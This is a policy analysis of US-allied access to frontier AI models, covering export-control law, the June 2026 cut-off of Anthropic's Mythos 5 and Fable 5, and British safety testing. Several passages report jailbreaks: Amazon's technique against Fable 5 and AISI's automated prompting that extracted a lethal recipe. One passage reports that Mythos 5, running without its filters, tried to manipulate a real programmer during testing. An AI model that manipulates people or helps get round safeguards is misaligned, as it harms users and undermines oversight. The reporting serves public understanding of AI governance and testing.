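# Bilateral access agreements for frontier AI: what nuclear, intelligence and NATO pacts can lend them

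## What an access agreement is, and what it has to settle

An access agreement for frontier AI is an arrangement between two governments that sets the terms on which one country may use the most capable AI models built in the other. The supplier state is home to the companies that hold the technology, and the partner state is the one whose ministries, firms and citizens want to use it. Governments have made pacts of this kind for decades over reactor fuel, intercepted communications and fighter aircraft. They mostly did without them for AI models because people in allied countries could open an account with an American company. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of the strongest models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and allied governments began asking for something steadier than case-by-case permission.

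"Frontier model" is a relative term. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can lose that status within a year. An agreement that listed its models by name would soon be out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, but other American companies and a few Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, also build frontier models. Most American allies depend on the American companies because they lack the computing power and money to train rivals. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, against 5% for the European Union.

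### Three forms of access

Nearly everyone who uses a frontier model has **hosted access**, meaning that the model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and the user sends prompts and receives answers over the internet. The user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Every prompt and reply passes through the supplier's machines, so the supplier can keep records, filter out dangerous requests, close an account or shut down the whole service. Abecassis and colleagues worry that the supplier could also copy a partner's sensitive data or secretly give the partner a worse service.

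Hosted access has two weak points for the supplier. First, companies cannot easily tell a user's nationality, which is why Anthropic responded to an order about foreigners by switching its models off for everyone. Second, a user can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models.

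**Evaluation access** goes to a testing body that wants to measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is, often before public release. The best-known foreign tester is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that in AISI's test of a simulated multi-step cyber-attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. A tester does not need the weights to run such a test, so the developer can keep the model on its own machines and end the access when it likes. The partner learns about the risks but gets no working tool for its banks or hospitals. Both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and British users lost it in June along with everyone else.

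Anyone with **a copy of the weights** and enough computing power can run the model without the developer, and can also change it, for instance by training away its refusals. The supplier can't see how the model is used or shut it off. It can rely only on legal terms, such as the licence with which Meta barred most military uses of its Llama models. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and no government needs an agreement to get those. The difficulty is getting the weights of the leading American models, which their developers don't publish.

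Access can fall between the first form and the third. If a cloud company hosts an American model in a data centre in Norway, for example, the weights have left the United States but no Norwegian customer holds them.

### How a government controls a company's model

The models belong to private companies, and Congress has passed no general licensing law for them. The government's main tool is export control. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the President power to regulate exports of sensitive goods and technology, and the Commerce Department administers the controls, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps a list of the items they control. An exporter of a listed item may need a licence, which is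 government permission for that transaction, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.

"Export" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the country in any manner, and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export", because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. If a Canadian engineer reads controlled designs in a San Francisco office, the law counts that as an export to Canada, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. A related rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces as *§ 734.15*, counts any inspection or conversation that reveals the technology as a release.

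Weights fit this scheme well, since they are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights alone would restrict the developer's own foreign researchers, including some it needs to repair the model's safeguards, while leaving ordinary customers unaffected, because weights never leave the company's servers.

Export controls fit hosted access badly. From 2009 BIS held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position through several official opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use under export control, which suggests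 that BIS did not already have that power. Five months later Commerce acted as though it did, and required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

There are two arguments for that step. The first is that if a user can rebuild much of a model from its answers through distillation, giving access comes close to giving the model away. The second, which Rozenshtein sets out, is that the answers themselves might be technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for an attack tool might qualify. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments unconvincing. On the first, BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled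 people can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a release. On the second, Commerce's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs.

The critics have the stronger argument on the text of the rules. But that should give a partner state little comfort, because an order of this kind takes effect within hours, long before a lawsuit could be decided.

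Commerce has not settled the point since. Its rule of 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position on remote use without overturning it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also deleted the control-list entry for the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and nobody enforced it.

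Because models have no list entry, Commerce has to proceed company by company, using "is informed" letters. Under § 744.22(b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, it may tell a single firm, by specific notice, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions because of an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters for years, mostly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and does not publish them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes.

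The June letter had the same form but a far wider reach. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to base a licence requirement for every foreign person on a provision about military intelligence in a handful of countries. Commerce also cited its power under the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. So Commerce did not have to consult the State Department, which looks after alliances, or the Pentagon. Commerce can loosen a control just as quickly. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the control on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

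Washington can also limit access to a model by asking the company to do so. On the day of that second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wide launch came after officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as de facto licensing. When Washington makes a request instead of issuing an order, a foreign government has no order to appeal.

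### What makes an agreement binding

A foreign ministry can sign a contract with an AI company. The contract creates legal duties under domestic law, but Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) states that a contract is not an international agreement. The ministry would have a claim against the company, but not against the US Commerce Department if it ordered the company to stop providing access. Only an arrangement between the two governments can restrain the supplier state, and the United States uses four main forms.

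In US law, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate before the President ratifies it, while in international law the word means any binding agreement between states. Treaties in the US sense make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Nearly all the rest are executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate for that vote.

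Executive agreements differ in where the President's authority comes from. Most rest on a statute that allows agreements within certain limits, and Congress may reserve the right to review the text before it takes effect. It does so for Section 123 agreements, which US law requires before significant civil nuclear exports. Other executive agreements rest on an earlier treaty, and some, called sole executive agreements, rest on the President's constitutional powers alone. A sole executive agreement binds the United States internationally as fully as a treaty does, but the President may promise only what the office can deliver without Congress. In recent reports to Congress, the State Department has cited the President's powers alone for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding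 Instruments* (2026).

An agreement on AI models would not fit neatly among these. It would have to limit how the Commerce Department uses the 2018 Act, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate on foreign commerce. Presidents have sometimes argued that authority to carry out a statute lets them make agreements under it, even where the statute does not mention agreements. Scholars dispute this, and the courts have not resolved it. A partner that wanted a secure legal basis would therefore ask for an act of Congress, which takes longer.

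The fourth form is the memorandum of understanding, or any other text that the parties do not intend to be legally binding. It creates political and moral pressure to comply but no legal duty. Governments like such texts because they are quick to conclude, and they use them for major matters too. The United States and Iran, for example, signed one in Islamabad in June 2026. Since a 2022 change in the law, the State Department has had to send Congress the important ones. Texts made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt, so an arrangement on models between two intelligence services might never reach Congress.

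For the first three forms, "binding" means that a breach violates international law, and the injured state may protest and respond with measures of its own. It does not mean that a court will order the supplier to resume deliveries, unless the agreement gives a court that power. Congress can also override the agreement in American courts by passing a later statute. An agreement may enter into force years after it is signed, and its main obligations do not apply until then.

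### Three questions for every case

The nuclear, intelligence and military pacts in the following sections differ widely in age and subject, so we compare them by asking the same three questions about each.

*What does the partner promise in return for access?* Usually it accepts limits on who may use the technology and for what purpose. It may also agree not to pass the technology on to a third country or company (a ban on retransfer), or to get the supplier's approval before steps such as altering what it received (prior consent). For AI, the promises might include a ban on distillation, or a duty to test models and report dangerous findings.

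An access agreement has to settle how the supplier checks that the partner is keeping to its terms. The checking measures, such as accounts, inspections and monitoring, are usually called safeguards. Hosted access makes part of this easy, because the company's own records show what the partner's users asked. But a defence ministry will not like a foreign company, and perhaps through it a foreign government, seeing those queries. If the partner has a copy of the weights, its queries stay private, but the supplier has to rely on visits or on trust.

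*Who may withdraw access, on what grounds, and with how much notice?* A suspension is temporary, while termination ends the agreement. Some pacts add a right of return, which lets the supplier demand its goods back after a breach. In June 2026 one department could withdraw access for reasons it gave only to the company, with only hours of notice to the company. Notice matters more for a hosted model than for most of the older technologies, because a hosted model stops working the same day, whereas a country that loses its supplier of reactor fuel still has the fuel already in the core.

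## The June 2026 cut-off of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic was already restricting access to its strongest model before the US government stepped in. In April 2026 it gave the first Mythos model only to the selected companies and agencies in Project Glasswing. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, and members used it to repair their own systems (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By June organisations in more than 15 countries had received it, but no European bank had, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

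On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 again went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, is the same underlying model with much heavier safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got just past the edge of what was blocked would still be some way from the abilities that worried the company most.

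### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. "Until further notice", the company needed an individual licence before it could send either model abroad or give it to any foreign person anywhere, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

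Anthropic cut off Americans too, although Lutnick had not ordered it to, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It left its older models running for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern.

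The government's reasons are less clear than the dates. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He offered no supporting facts. A report from Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, seems to have prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. According to Axios, the administration says Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Officials had also complained that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South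 Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

These worries call for different remedies. If the safeguards have a flaw, the company should repair it, and until then an American user can exploit it as easily as a foreign one. If one partner is suspect, the company can drop that partner. A ban on all foreigners neither repairs the flaw nor singles out the suspect partner. Export law does allow Commerce to impose one, however, because that law governs what reaches foreign persons and gives the department no general power to recall a faulty product.

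On 12 June Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, so the first description seems to have slightly understated the problem. But Anthropic then ran the same tests on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had good reason to play the matter down, but it named the models, so outsiders could check the claim, and the government has published no technical account of its own.

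### How the models came back

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, and Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The approval covered their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at a listed American firm could use Mythos 5 again, but the Canadian government could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the control on Fable 5 in place.

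A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for about 19, though press accounts of the episode's length range from two to three weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public worldwide | Glasswing partners only |
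| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for every foreign person | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | Still off | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Back worldwide on 1 July | US organisations; talks continue on foreign partners |

The last cell of the table matters most to allies, because the government still had a say over who got Mythos 5 after its order ended. From 30 June no export control prevented Anthropic from supplying its foreign Glasswing partners, but the company wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend the model to partners at home and abroad. On 1 July it added a line announcing that access to both models was restored, without mentioning the foreign partners.

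Lutnick attached conditions to the release. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a reprinted Reuters story, reports him saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the detailed terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

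Anthropic published its own list, which goes further. It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests, which go to an older model instead. This affects users abroad too, although no foreign government took part in the talks that led to the change.

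### The allies' response

Britain acted first. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order pressing the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Telegraph quoted a source who gave the request "zero chance". An administration official called an exemption for any country, even a G7 member, "completely illogical", according to a New York Post story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had also indicated any relaxation would more likely apply globally. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply globally.

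The British complaints about the refusal overlooked a practical obstacle. Anthropic could not have exempted British users of Fable 5 at short notice because it could not identify its users' nationalities. It could exempt a list of named organisations, and the relief of 26 June took that form. Britain could have asked for its banks and its cyber agency to be added to the list, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

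On Sunday 14 June, a group of cybersecurity executives and researchers published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asking the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). Early reports counted more than 80 signatures and later ones more than 120. The signatories argued that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Defenders had lost a tool for finding their own weak points, while attackers still had rival models.

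The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, after the cut-off. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026). At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed the idea of "trusted partners" with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A limited number of partners, which could be countries or companies, would be exempt from the ban on foreign users. The sources did not say which the allies preferred. The choice matters because Commerce can write and rewrite a list of companies alone, as it did eleven days later, while a status for countries would need an agreed test of which countries qualify and what they owe in return.

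The allies argued for the idea on security grounds, saying the best models would let them build stronger defences against China. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron added a commercial argument, that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks.

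The leaders reached no agreement on access. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that they issued no joint declaration on it, and that Macron instead announced that several democratic powers would start building a cooperation platform in the coming months. The leaders did ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that they also endorsed shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. A country could meet these testing commitments and still have no right to use the models it tests.

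The pressure eased because Fable 5 came back. No public report up to early December 2026 records an agreed trusted-partner scheme for allied states. The weeks Macron had spoken of became months, and each ally got what it could. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, having already launched Mythos 5.1 (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British testers lost early access to new models when the administration asked developers not to share them before release, and regained it after the administration dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In November ten governments, including Britain, Japan and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, an effort to protect sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse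 (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. In the last week of June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while Washington was still restricting their access to the models those supply chains help produce.

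### The American system that grew around the episode

Ten days before the cut-off, President Trump had already set up a review system on paper. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. According to Spencer Fane's summary, officials may have a model for up to 30 days. National security and cybersecurity officials were to devise, within 60 days, a classified way of measuring models to determine which ones count as "covered frontier models". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the government sees a covered model before any other "trusted partner" does. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

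That disclaimer was hard to reconcile with the letter of 12 June. The order gave Lutnick no power to stop a release, so he relied on export law instead. But a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme now knew what could happen to a company whose model displeased the government. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later was the first sign of how companies would behave. OpenAI called the launch a short-term step towards a repeatable process, and said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

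Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It finished the framework for testing models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished a month later. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read it are large, that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the text, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it made public.

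The term "trusted partner" has changed meaning since Evian and now refers to a White House programme that lets chosen companies use the most advanced models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported in September that companies were eager to join but could not work out the rules of membership. For a foreign government, this is worse than a strict published rule because it can't tell which models will be covered, how long the early period will last, or what would put its own hospitals or power companies on the list.

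The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by early December the White House's AI task force had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and had set a deadline for an external auditor. The six companies have signed an accord with the administration. An auditor would at least let someone other than the officials and the companies see the evidence.

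### The argument over government gatekeeping

The administration has said little in its own defence, but there is a serious case for what it did. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. It also concedes that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Fable 5 makes the same underlying model, with safeguards, available to a very large number of people. On this view, a government that waits for proof of a universal jailbreak will act too late. It is better to switch the model off while it investigates the report, and 18 days is a short interruption. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, defended the episode in roughly these terms, citing how fast the department had worked to protect security and American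 leadership. Mayer Brown, which doubts the legal basis, accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military use some factual support.

Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wants the power to rest on a statute and a transparent process grounded in technical facts, and it argues that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told the G7 leaders that governments should decide: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The dispute is therefore mostly about procedure. In a letter of 18 June published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that Congress set for controlling an emerging technology, and asked for the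 factual basis for the supposed military-intelligence risk. Kessler, the export-control chief, answered only part of this in July when telling a House committee about the lack of a review by other departments. In August, Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) complained that the government and the company had settled the matter out of public view.

Other critics look at the policy's effects. Chatham House calls the policy volatile and notes that models like Mythos help cyber defenders worldwide, so a sudden withdrawal leaves them exposed. RUSI has a democratic concern, that the question of who may use these models is moving out of open politics and into the closed world of national security. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the US policy group the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes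 AI systems on faith in institutions, and asks for evidence that outsiders can verify.

The need for speed is a good argument for the first letter, but it does not justify what followed. Once the models were off, the government had time to explain itself to the six other G7 members, but it left them to learn of the Amazon report from the press and Anthropic. Speed also does not explain why the testing framework stayed secret for weeks after it was finished. Parts of such a framework have to be secret, since a published list of dangerous abilities and test questions would help people misuse the models. Publishing the rules on who gets access and how an organisation applies would not carry that risk.

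### The terms the allies had

No ally had promised Washington anything in return for access to the models, whether to police its own users or to keep the models from third parties. The conditions were all between the Commerce Department and Anthropic. Foreign users had accepted Anthropic's terms of service, including a significant one under which the company keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Britain was therefore asking the White House for a favour, with no record of kept promises to point to.

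Anthropic ran the checks itself, through classifiers, monitoring and stored data. After 30 June the US government gained some insight into them, because Anthropic must now report malicious activity to it. No allied government gained the same insight. Anthropic has told the US government that it will report signs of misuse, but it has made no public commitment to tell the British government if the account belongs to a British firm.

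Allies had no protection against losing access. Commerce notified only Anthropic, on a Friday evening, and cited grounds broad enough to fit almost any capable model. No foreign government had a forum in which to object, although a private customer, Legion LegalTech, was able to sue in a US court to have the order struck down. The company used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. There was also no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

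American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the public regained access to Fable 5 five days later. At that point, the foreign members of Project Glasswing, some of whom had been using Mythos for weeks before the ban, were still waiting for Anthropic and the government to settle their return.

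## Britain's early access to American models for safety testing

The British government already had access to American models for safety testing when it sought an exemption in June that would have let its people use them. Since 2023, American developers have let its testing body, AISI, examine their strongest models, usually before release. They do so voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to hold back their new models.

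### What the testers do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, and that June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes a sharp turn, after which both bodies work only on security risks. That seems too strong for AISI, which still studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and whether they could evade human control. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

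Much of the work involves attacking a model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes testers asking an AI tool how to make a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

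Other tests, such as the simulated attacks that AISI runs on practice networks called cyber ranges, measure a model's abilities. In May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic had launched the first version a month earlier. A government that sees such results early has some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

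How much testers learn depends on what the developer gives them. Anyone with an account can probe a released model, but only with its finished safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both bodies prototypes of its safeguards before launch, so that they could attack them while the company could still change the design. Anthropic concluded that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated flaws.

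Deeper access also makes testing riskier. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported in August that the model, running without its safety filters, had tried to manipulate a real programmer. A supplier state could reasonably ask a foreign tester to show that it can contain such a model.

### What the two governments have signed

On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, share information and carry out at least one joint test. The joint test was to use a publicly accessible model, so neither government undertook to obtain unreleased models for the other. The institutes would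 share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed, so a developer could use its contract with one institute to keep findings from the other.

The next agreement was much broader. The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025. It covers nuclear energy, quantum computing and AI, and mentions the two institutes in a single bullet point. According to the full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the institutes are to work towards best practice in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchange talent. The deal does not repeat the joint test or the promise to share information across all their activities, both of which were in the 2024 summary. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology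 Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The 2024 memorandum formally remains in place because the deal does not affect existing agreements.

Later that autumn the United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, both would refocus CAISI's partnership with the local AI safety institute on "metrology and standards innovation". The announcement does not mention understanding the most advanced models, which the British deal does include, and it describes no duty to supply models for testing.

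None of this gives Britain any legal rights. The two governments agreed in the 2025 text that it creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither of them to spend money. The 2024 memorandum is also only a list of intentions. Either side can leave the 2025 deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. AI companies signed neither text, so even a binding version would not have obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to submit a model unless the US government had also undertaken to compel them.

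The British deal has not properly started either. The two governments agreed that it would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade pact, the Economic Prosperity Deal, and the trade talks went badly. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, blames disputes over American farm products, British online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. British ministers have avoided calling the deal suspended. Asked in Parliament in January 2026 whether it was, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government looked forward to "resuming work" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). The Financial Times reported in February that talks had restarted. In April Narayan was still describing discussions about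 "future governance and delivery timelines", according to Parallel Parliament, and in June members were still asking about the ministerial working group that was supposed to oversee the deal. In late October Kirkwood described the revival as partial, with the tax and the online safety rules unresolved and Washington threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

Yet AISI kept testing American models throughout the pause, including Mythos Preview in May and Mythos 5 during the summer. The developers granted its access, so the stalled government deal did not interrupt it, and reviving the deal would not make that access more secure.

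### CAISI's agreements with developers

The American testing body also works by agreement with the companies. It signed its first partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", which the government had renegotiated to match President Trump's AI action plan and instructions from the Commerce Secretary (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

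CAISI may test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers who are refused by a guarded model learn little about what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak or with a stolen copy of the weights. Experts from other departments can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

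NIST presents the agreements as support for "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement lists no penalty for a company that declines. Formally, then, CAISI depends on developers' consent much as AISI does. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and AISI has no comparable leverage over a company in San Francisco.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved organisations only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that American vetting bodies received the model but AISI did not, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic release. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only US organisations could have the model for now and that it was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. Asked about the omission, Britain's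 Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The same week, AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for its cybersecurity abilities. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that British officials worried about a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

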